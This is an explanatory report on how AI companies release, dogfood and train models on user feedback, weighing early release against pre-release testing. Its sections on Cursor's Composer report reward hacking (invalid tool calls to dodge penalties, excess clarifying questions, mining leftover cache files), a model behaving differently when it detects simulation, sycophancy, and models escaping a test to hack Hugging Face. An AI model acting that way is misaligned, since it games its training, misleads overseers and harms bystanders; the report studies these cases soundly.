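# Fast AI model releases, staff testing and user feedback: the trade-off with careful evaluation

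## How a new model version reaches staff and users

Companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, regularly train a new version, test it and replace the old one with it, under either a new name or the existing one. Employees often use the new version before anyone outside the company does, and after release the company studies how customers use it. This cycle has become much shorter. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, together released a major model about every ten weeks in 2023 and about every three weeks in 2026. Some companies now train the next version on users' reactions within hours. A shorter cycle lets a company learn from real use sooner but leaves it less time to test each version before release.

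### From training to release

Training has two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, which gives it most of its knowledge. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o, describes post-training and the checks that follow it in unusually plain terms. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, the training system rates the responses, and each update adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make highly rated responses more likely.

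Reinforcement learning trains a model to raise this rating, called the reward signal. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. In the simplest case, the total reward is a weighted sum, R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, so adding a new term without changing the other weights reduces the influence of the existing terms.

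One of those terms can come from users. A user signal is anything users do that a company reads as a judgement of the model, such as a thumbs-up, an accepted edit, an annoyed follow-up or a return visit. These signals are plentiful and come from the people the product is for, but they can encourage reward hacking and sycophancy. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of truth or their interests. A model that flatters users to get thumbs-ups is doing both. Another reason training on live use favours speed is that reinforcement learning generally works best with on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that the company is updating. Ratings of an older version's replies reflect habits the new one may have lost.

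Engineers periodically save a checkpoint, a version of the model's weights that they can test, serve to users or train further. OpenAI's practice in 2025 was to test many small training changes separately, merge them into one candidate, and evaluate that candidate for launch. Changes that tested well separately might not work well when combined.

Engineers usually start with offline evaluation, running the candidate model on a fixed set of prompts or tasks without live users. These tests are repeatable, and failures don't harm users, but they cover only the cases someone thought to include. OpenAI tries to narrow that gap with Deployment Simulation, which replays past conversations using an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave in use.

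Employees are often the first to use a candidate model for real work. Internal deployment means making a model available for such work inside the company that built it, whether or not the purpose is to test it. Dogfooding is a narrower practice in which staff use their company's own unreleased product in their daily work and report what they find. In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic reported that its staff said the model could work out the fix for a complex bug spanning several systems, and that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 a few weeks earlier were now within reach. These comments appeared in a launch announcement, which would be expected to feature favourable impressions.

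A company may next offer early access, which lets selected customers or volunteers outside the company use the unreleased model. With *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI opened a limited preview on 26 June 2026, after what it described as multiple weeks of looking for weaknesses and hardening the system against attack. General release began 13 days later. A company can also compare the new and old versions in an A/B test, which gives a random selection of users the new version while the rest keep the old one.

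A new model seldom reaches everyone at once. 9to5Mac reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to all paying users. After release, monitoring replaces testing. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, monitoring of GPT-6 Astra includes automated checks on its work as an agent, which can raise a safety alert or stop a conversation for review. Fixes at this stage are common. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had made the model worse at understanding images. It advised developers whose products relied on images to rerun their own evaluations. In March it had fixed a smaller bug of the same kind in GPT-5.4, eight days after that model's release.

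If the problem is more serious, the company can roll back the release, which means withdrawing the new version and restoring the previous one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a small example from June 2025. The company had changed its o4-mini model to improve the length of its responses, but reversed the change less than a week later because its monitoring tools had detected a rise in content flags. A rollback takes time (about 24 hours for GPT-4o in April 2025) and cannot undo conversations that have already taken place.

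### Which checks could block a launch

A launch-blocking evaluation is a test whose failure stops a release. In May 2025 OpenAI sorted its pre-release checks into four groups and described only the safety evaluations as launch-blocking.

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. Experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well also did hands-on checks, informally called "vibe checks". They spent significant time with each candidate and relied partly on taste to look for problems that automated tests might miss. After the safety checks, OpenAI ran small A/B tests and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side responses, and patterns of use.

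The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. For the most capable models, OpenAI also checked whether a release could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and had people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses (red teaming). It tested for hallucination (fluent false statements) and deception too, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch, and no release test tracked sycophancy. A model that helped an attacker could therefore fail outright, but if it misled or flattered ordinary users, someone had to decide to hold it back, possibly despite good results.

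OpenAI promised to change this by treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It would rely on proxy measurements or qualitative impressions if necessary. It also promised to give hands-on checks more weight and, in some cases, to add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteered to give feedback before launch. The limited releases of 2026 resemble that alpha phase in form, but GPT-6 Astra went to selected organisations because of its ability in cybersecurity, not to gather volunteers' opinions of its manner. It is harder to tell from OpenAI's release notes whether behaviour tests now block launches, because the notes leave out the candidates it held back.

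### Dogfooding software and dogfooding a model

The word dogfooding comes from Microsoft. In 1988 Paul Maritz, a manager there, sent an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" to Brian Valentine, the test manager for a networking product, challenging him to get more people inside the company to use it. Microsoft's *Microspeak* (2011) defines dogfooding as "taking the product you are working on and using it in production". For the Windows team, that meant installing a recent build on their own computers. The developers of Windows NT wrote the operating system on machines running its daily builds, which crashed often at first. A programmer who broke the build stopped colleagues from working and found out at once.

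That discipline depends on people noticing faults and being able to reproduce them. A language model picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An employee who finds a rare fault may be unable to show it to anyone else. Many faults are also matters of degree, which makes them harder to recognize than a software crash. A model that is slightly too agreeable may give a hundred replies that each look defensible. Programmers can often fix faulty lines of code without changing the rest, but further training to correct one of a model's habits may disturb others.

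A model may also help to build its successor. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (Xinzhiyuan), in *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), reported Anthropic's estimate that the share of AI research and development work Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. At OpenAI, by mid-August, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many eight-hour days as the human researchers. Staff who use a faulty model for such work can carry its faults into the code, data and tests for the next one.

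### How often new versions arrive

新智元 also counted flagship models, meaning a company's leading releases. Between 1 January and 22 September 2026, it found eight from Anthropic and six from OpenAI, an average of one every 19 days. For 2023, it cited a widely shared chart showing a gap of 73 days. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 flagships in the same period of 2026.

It is possible to rebuild the total of 14 from OpenAI's release pages and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*:

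| Date (2026) | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 5 March | | GPT-5.4 |
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 16 April | Claude Opus 4.7 | |
| 24 April | | GPT-5.5 (date for developers) |
| 28 May | Claude Opus 4.8 | |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | |
| 9 July | | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | |
| 3 September | | GPT-6 Astra |
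| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Sol |

Three of these models are debatable inclusions. Mythos Preview was open by invitation only, for defensive cybersecurity; GPT-5.3-Codex is primarily a coding model; and GPT-6 Sol is a cheaper version of GPT-6 Astra. Excluding them lowers the count to 11, or one every 24 days. Keeping all three and adding Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 raises it to 16, or one every 17 days. The 2023 figure also depends on which models are counted. A gap of 73 days implies five models that year, which fits Claude 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 plus OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, but endoflife.date, a site that tracks product lifecycles, also lists six minor Claude versions for 2023. With minor versions left out of both years, the pace has roughly tripled or quadrupled.

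The 19-day figure combines releases from two companies, each of which develops several models in parallel, so it doesn't show how long a company has to test a model. Within Anthropic's Opus line, the gaps between releases from May 2025 to February 2026 were 75, 111 and 73 days, and the next four were 70, 42, 57 and 60. The average fell from 86 days to 57, a real but much smaller change. Much of the remaining increase in Anthropic's releases came from a second line, Mythos and Fable.

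Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, predicted in September that the rate would reach one model a day by early 2027. Releases that autumn give little support for his prediction. By the same rule as in the table, four flagships came out in the nine weeks after 22 September, an average of one every 16 days: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists the last two.

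In the same 265 days, OpenAI also replaced the model behind ChatGPT at least five times without renaming it, on 10 February, 16 March, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. It announced most of these changes. For the August change, for instance, OpenAI published a separate announcement, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), in which it promised more reliable facts and more focused answers. This is better than in August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and admitted that it could not yet say exactly how the responses differed.

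In 2025 the company also promised to announce every update, "subtle" or not, and explain the known limitations. But the release notes for the February, March and May updates list improvements and no limitations. The June replacement has a brief entry in the developer changelog, which doesn't describe what changed, and no entry in the model release notes. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time its GPT-5.2 Thinking model spent on a question, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It unintentionally reduced the time for the "Extended" setting too, which is for people who want the model to think longer, and restored it 25 days later.

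A model's name is therefore a poor guide to which version someone is using. Releasebot recorded that OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for free users on 29 October 2026 but did not change the main GPT-6 model on two of the paid plans. Models also go out of use quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October, less than six months after its release. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reported data from the web-hosting company Vercel that put a model's half-life in use at six weeks. An outside researcher who needs several months to study a model may finish after most of its users have stopped using it.

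People disagree about whether companies should release a model early and learn from its use, finish testing it first, or build tests that keep pace with releases. They also disagree about whether users' approval shows that a model benefits them, which problems staff find and miss when they use it, what a short trial can detect, and whether use inside the company is a safe first stage.

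## The case for releasing early and learning from use

Supporters of early release argue that a company should release each new version of a model soon, watch closely how people use it and correct what goes wrong. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. Supporters give four reasons: use reveals behavior that a fixed set of tests beforehand cannot, simulated users differ from real ones, small and frequent changes are easier to trace and reverse than large ones, and what a company learns from one version improves the next. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has the fastest published cycle. It has retrained one model on users' reactions about every two hours and another about every five.

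### Iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI expects a steady series of more useful systems, with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, as one point along the way. Each model is then close enough to the next for lessons to carry over. OpenAI adds that releasing models along the way gives society time to adapt to each step and lets people use better models sooner. It used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden jump from systems that solve toy problems to systems that change the world. Experience with weak models would then be a poor guide to the powerful one, and a company could only practise by handling current models with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI gives this as its reason for holding back GPT-2, an early text generator, over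 fears of malicious use.

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI for several years, disputes this account of GPT-2. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it had learned at each stage, which is also iterative deployment. If he is right, a company can release a model cautiously and still learn from each stage, and the disagreement is about how much evidence it should gather at one stage before moving to the next.

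OpenAI's case also depends on each model resembling the one before it. The company concedes that lessons from earlier models, or from other training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. It would probably test such a model in secure settings, and might limit it to trusted users or release only the tools and technologies the model had developed.

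### What tests leave out

The oldest evidence that tests miss problems comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI opened to outside developers in June 2020. Two years later, OpenAI reported that people often misused its models in ways other than those it had feared most, and that it had found limitations in existing evaluations.

OpenAI wrote in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." It published this after employees' use of a long-running model exposed failures that its tests had missed and led it to pause access. The failures are good evidence that use exposes faults, but OpenAI found them while access was limited and monitored, so they don't show that a company needs to release a model widely to find such faults.

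Cursor has measured part of the gap between tests and use for coding models. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that scores on public benchmarks often track a model's usefulness only loosely, and gives four reasons. Many benchmark tasks are isolated bug fixes or abstract puzzles. Their instructions are far more detailed than a real developer's would be. The tasks come from public code, so models may have memorised the solutions. And the scoring mostly covers whether the code works, although developers also care about readability, cost, speed and how the agent behaves along the way. On SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of bug-fixing tasks, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and the much larger GPT-5 scored 74.9%, a difference that is a poor guide to how they compare on broader work.

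Cursor responded with CursorBench, a private test built from its own engineers' coding sessions. The median CursorBench task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. Its instructions are also shorter, with a median of 390 characters compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task described in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, the user pastes in an error trace and adds only the word "fix". CursorBench somewhat complicates the case for early release, because it shows that a company can use its own experience to build a better offline evaluation and close part of the gap between testing and real use without involving customers.

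In simulated training, a coding model can work on a copy of a real project and run real commands, but nobody is there to interrupt it, change their mind or lose patience. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, call the resulting gap between training and use the "train-test mismatch" and write that "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it." A company can train a second model to play the user, but the coding model then learns to satisfy that model, including whatever it gets wrong about real users.

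A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes distinguish fake environments from real ones, and that in fake ones it tries tricks that earn more reward. A company that tests such a model in simulation measures behaviour that its users won't see.

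### Small steps

The claim about small changes comes from ordinary software engineering. If a company changes one thing and complaints rise the next day, it has one change to investigate, rather than the dozens it might have after merging six months of changes into a single release. A small change is also easier to reverse, because the previous version is only hours or days old and few people have adapted their work to the new one. OpenAI describes its own method similarly: "we move forward taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously".

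Finding faults through frequent releases works less well for language models than for other software. Each round of training can adjust all of a model's weights at once, so engineers may know which checkpoint introduced a fault without knowing what in the training caused it. They can also miss a gradual decline. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours could release about 34 in a week. If each were 0.1% worse than the last in some respect, no single comparison would look alarming, but the model would be 3.3% worse after a week and about 13% worse after a month. To catch such a decline, the company has to compare new versions with a fixed older version as well as with the version they replace.

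A company can apply what it learns from use to the next version in two ways. Engineers can study the failures and change the tests, the training or the product. OpenAI reports that when it improved its long-running model's performance on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use, although it gives no figures. The company can also train directly on users' reactions, which is much faster because nobody has to diagnose each failure first.

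### How Cursor trains its code-completion model

Cursor took the direct route with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. (SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 and has since renamed the editor Grok Build, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build*.) Tab can suggest an edit whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and the user accepts it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing.

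In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival to Cursor, used a separate filter to hide some code suggestions. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how Cursor instead trained the model itself to hold back some suggestions.

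Suppose Tab should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Cursor's illustration, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. If p = 0.4, showing the suggestion gives an expected reward of 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is better than the zero for showing nothing. If p = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. For any threshold t, a reward of 1 − t for acceptance and −t for rejection gives an expected reward of p − t, which is positive only when p is above t. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of a suggestion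 and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

The training system never observes p. It sees only whether each user pressed the key. Policy gradient methods can learn from such single outcomes. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, and here the policy is the Tab model. The model acts with some randomness, and each update makes actions with positive rewards more likely and actions with negative rewards less likely. In symbols,

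∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward that follows. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over the actions that the model itself takes.

If Tab shows suggestions at 100 similar moments and users accept 40, the acceptances push the model towards showing suggestions at such moments with a total strength of 40 × 0.75 = 30, while the 60 rejections push it the other way with a strength of 60 × 0.25 = 15. The model therefore becomes more likely to show a suggestion. If users accept only 10, the totals are 7.5 and 22.5, and it becomes less likely to show one. The model adjusts in this way without anyone having to estimate the chance that users will accept.

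Because E is an average over the model's own actions, the formula holds only for on-policy data. Statisticians can partly correct older data by giving more weight to actions the new version would take more often. But the estimates become noisier the more the two versions differ, and weighting cannot recover a user's reaction to a suggestion the old version never made.

Cursor therefore has to release each checkpoint to users before taking the next training step. When Jackson and colleagues described the system, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next one took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so two hours would supply about 33 million. Frequent release is part of this training method, and a company that waited a month between releases could take only one fully on-policy step a month.

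The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of opportunities stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which was the purpose of the reward. Cursor doesn't say whether it changed anything else in the new model, so training on user reactions may not account for all of the improvement.

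### The five-hour loop for a coding agent

Composer is a harder case. It is an agent, which means that it works through a task in many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code under a user's direction. No single keypress shows whether it did well. Daily Dose of DS, an online data-science course, dates Cursor's account of its live training for Composer to March 2026. The cycle has five steps:

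1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. Each cycle collects billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
2. Cursor's software turns those responses into rewards.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the weights and updates them.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse at anything they cover.
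5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The process takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. A version that fails the tests in step 4 isn't released, but the tests have to be short and automatic to fit into that time. Cursor serves the new versions through Auto, a setting that chooses the model for the user, so many people may not know that the model has changed.

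Cursor has not published its reward formula, and Cassano declined to describe the signal in the Sequoia Capital interview. Daily Dose of DS gives two plausible examples: whether the user kept an edit, and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Jackson and colleagues say that such signals are noisy even when the data is fully on-policy, so each update needs a large batch. They add that older data would make the model more likely to over-optimise, continuing to exaggerate a behaviour after it had stopped helping.

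Live training also can't compare repeated attempts at the same task, as simulated training can. In simulation, a model can attempt a task 16 or 128 times. If 14 of 16 attempts succeed, the task was easy and the two failures stand out as mistakes. A real user's request gets only one attempt, so it's unclear whether a poor result came from a bad choice by the model or a hard request. Dmytro Dzhulgakov, whose company Fireworks supplied infrastructure for Composer's training, made this point in the Sequoia Capital interview. He added that failed attempts in live training affect customers, whereas in simulation they only waste some computing time.

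For these reasons, Cursor does most of its training before any user is involved. Composer first learns to reason and use tools in simulation. Cassano called it a paradox that people have to use a model before it can learn from them, but won't use a bad one. Dzhulgakov described the later training on real use as the "cherry on top". The loop is good evidence that use can improve an already capable model, but not that it can replace the earlier training and testing.

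Cursor compared the results for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but Cursor gives no sample sizes, error ranges or starting rates. If half of all edits stayed in the code before and 2.28% is a relative increase, about one more edit in every 88 would now stay. That would matter across millions of edits, although a single programmer would hardly notice it. The shorter wait is the largest change, and it might explain some of the fall in annoyed replies. The first two measures also resemble the signals Cursor probably trained on. If so, the results show that the training improved what it was meant to improve, which is a weaker finding than an improvement on an independent measure of quality.

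### Are reward hacks really bug reports?

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases in which Composer learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Both happened because, as with the Tab reward, an action worth zero is better than any action with a negative expected reward. Cursor intended this for Tab, which gets zero for making no suggestion, but it accidentally gave Composer two more ways to avoid a negative reward during training.

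The first involved the tool calls Composer issues to read a file or run a command. The training system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing one when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't penalize asking too often. Cursor noticed the change through its monitoring and altered the reward. Otherwise, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

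Cursor accepts that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, because a model can learn to exploit every part of the system that collects and processes user reactions. But it argues that hacks are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and react when they don't get it, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

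That is true only of hacks that somebody notices, and Cursor's examples show how much noticing them depends on the company's monitoring. The excess questions showed up in a measurement of how often Composer edited code. Users might never have reported them, since any one clarifying question looks sensible and the fault was visible only in the total. Cursor doesn't say how it discovered the broken tool calls. The regression tests apparently failed to catch at least the over-cautious versions. This supports the claim that fixed tests miss things, but it also means customers used a faulty model until Cursor corrected the reward.

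A hack that pleases users is much harder to find. Composer receives most of its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the code looks right and works at first but contains a security hole, the user keeps it, and the training system records a success. Cursor writes that raising the reward leads to a better model "by definition" if the reward truly captures what users want. This assumes there is no reward hacking, because a reward hack is a case where the reward fails to capture what users want.

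Cursor can also discover cheating and other unwanted behavior without live users. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks from simulated training, where Cursor had deleted features from real codebases and asked the model to rebuild them. In one attempt, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted piece of the answer. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both hacks with AI monitoring tools. While training Composer 2, Cursor had also noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the terminal and ignoring its other tools, and had added rewards to correct such habits.

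### Learning from use at other companies

Few other companies have described a process as fast. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf code editor, learned from use in slower rounds. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition trained a bug-detecting model with the company Applied Compute, gave successive versions to staff and retrained the model between rounds, with people deciding what each round of feedback meant.

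Staff complained, for example, that an early version reported too many bugs that weren't real. Its target had been the F1 score, which balances precision (the share of reported bugs that are real) against recall (the share of real bugs that it reports). Cognition switched to a version called F0.5, which gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R)

A model with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 has the same F1 score, 0.62, as a model with those figures reversed. On F0.5, the first scores 0.54 and the second 0.71, so switching from F1 to F0.5 favours the model that raises fewer false alarms. Automatic training on user reactions might have reached a similar balance, but it couldn't have resolved another complaint, that the model reported bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. Cognition's engineers realised that the model had no efficient tool for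 this, so they built one and retrained the model with it.

Cognition also used staff behaviour to decide how long the model should take. It measured how soon people switched away after starting a check, and based the penalty for a slow answer on the share who would already have left. It added this penalty only at the end of training, because when it trained for speed and accuracy together from the start, the model tended to become very fast and miss real bugs. The finished model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks like those in its training, and reduced the gap in F1 from 0.49 to 0.29 on bugs from Cognition's own code. The company doesn't separate the effect of staff feedback from that of the rest of the training.

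xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which SpaceX absorbed in February 2026, has made a bolder claim on thinner evidence. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a retailer's blog, says that Grok 4.20 updates its abilities every week on the basis of real use, and quotes Elon Musk as saying that "major upgrades are still landing every week". Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of releasing the model, collecting feedback, learning from it and checking the result in an A/B test. The named versions came more slowly, with the first public beta on 17 February and Beta 2 on 3 March. Smaller updates may have arrived in between. But without published measurements like Cursor's, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from users' reactions and how much from ordinary retraining.

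On 28 June 2026, Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla employees had begun testing Grok 4.5, and that SpaceX would release a new model trained from scratch every month for the rest of the year, as Sina reported in *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型* (2026). The public got Grok 4.5 11 days later, on 9 July, after what PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) called positive feedback in testing. Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026), and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). The gaps between releases were 34 and 40 days, close to the monthly pace Musk promised but getting longer.

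### Longer tasks slow the loop

Cursor now also helps train the Grok models, starting with Grok 4.5, as Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. Cursor's fast loop may not suit future models, because the company has to wait for users to react before it can learn from them. Programmers judge a Tab suggestion almost at once, and the training loop for Tab took about two hours. Feedback on Composer arrived within an hour, and its loop took five hours. If an agent works in the background for most of a day, releasing a checkpoint every five hours would replace the model before users had seen its results.

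Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on such tasks to become less frequent but clearer, since the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano said that Cursor was still trying to shorten the loop while it found the right settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks grew. Longer tasks also make each reaction harder to interpret, because if a user rejects the result of several hundred steps, the training system has to identify which steps were at fault.

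Cursor's published progress since March has come mainly from simulated training. It credits the improvement in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, and it used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2. One of the new methods is meant to identify the faulty step. For example, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor's system inserts a short reminder of the available tools at that point, records how the reminder changes the model's choice, and trains the model to make the better choice without it. Cursor applied this method to the model's coding style and communication with users, which it says existing benchmarks measure poorly.

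## The case for finishing the tests first

Supporters of testing first argue that companies shouldn't wait for users to reveal faults that could cause severe or irreversible harm. Cursor can learn from its customers' reactions because a bad code suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a programmer's time. Finding out everything a model can do takes weeks, and a fixed launch date turns the tests into a formality. Users and bystanders also haven't agreed to be part of an experiment. On this view, a company should finish its most important tests before release, and delay the launch if they take longer than expected.

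### Harms that a rollback cannot undo

Releasing a model early depends on the company being able to correct mistakes afterwards. It can withdraw a model with an irritating manner in about a day, but it can't retrieve instructions for making a pathogen once someone has copied them. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, to do more safety testing. According to the OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the company could not take the weights back once released.

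OpenAI, the best-known advocate of early release, accepts this argument for the worst cases. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers risks such as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. OpenAI commits not to release a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But for many forms of manipulation, such as propaganda campaigns, it considers monitoring after release a better defence than testing beforehand. The two sides therefore disagree more about which harms justify a delay, and how long it should last, than about whether to test first.

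The argument from consent is harder to apply. Users arguably accept some risk when they agree to a company's terms, although they may not know when a new version has replaced the old one. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital never agreed to that risk. Testing before release doesn't obtain the hospital's consent either. It only lowers the chance of harm, so the argument supports careful testing without settling how much is enough. Tests can also harm bystanders, as when OpenAI models broke out of an internal test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

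### Certifying models like aircraft

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed making such tests a legal requirement. He compared advanced models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies depend on but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. In the United States, an airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Amodei wants a similar rule for AI, under which a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model doesn't meet high safety standards.

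Under his proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency, or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risks, the government could block the release, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism.

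Anthropic previously supported milder laws that only required companies to disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei writes that strict rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers, because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. He now considers the risks clear, especially because of the threat to computer security that Claude Mythos Preview revealed.

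The comparison with aircraft is weakest on updates. An aircraft certificate covers a particular design, and the manufacturer needs approval for major changes. OpenAI often replaces the model behind ChatGPT without renaming it. A certification system for AI would need a rule about how much a model can change before it counts as a new one, and Amodei's essay doesn't include one. His four risks also don't cover flattery, false statements or bad advice, so a model could pass every required test and still serve its users badly.

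### Where the time goes

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, and usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that went wrong. In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do without human help, spent two weeks evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model.

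A language model only produces text, so evaluators need a harness, the software that gives the model a task, carries out its commands and returns the results. METR already had a harness and 170 tasks. Evaluators who want to test a new kind of ability have to build the harness and tasks first.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

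Such an estimate is useful only if the evaluators have drawn out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. METR let the model use up to 32 million tokens on each attempt, its largest budget so far, and tried two other harnesses. With OpenAI's own Codex harness, on a slightly different set of tasks, the estimated horizon fell below an hour. An evaluator with time for only that harness would have arrived at less than half of METR's figure. In its governance framework, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may get the model to do later.

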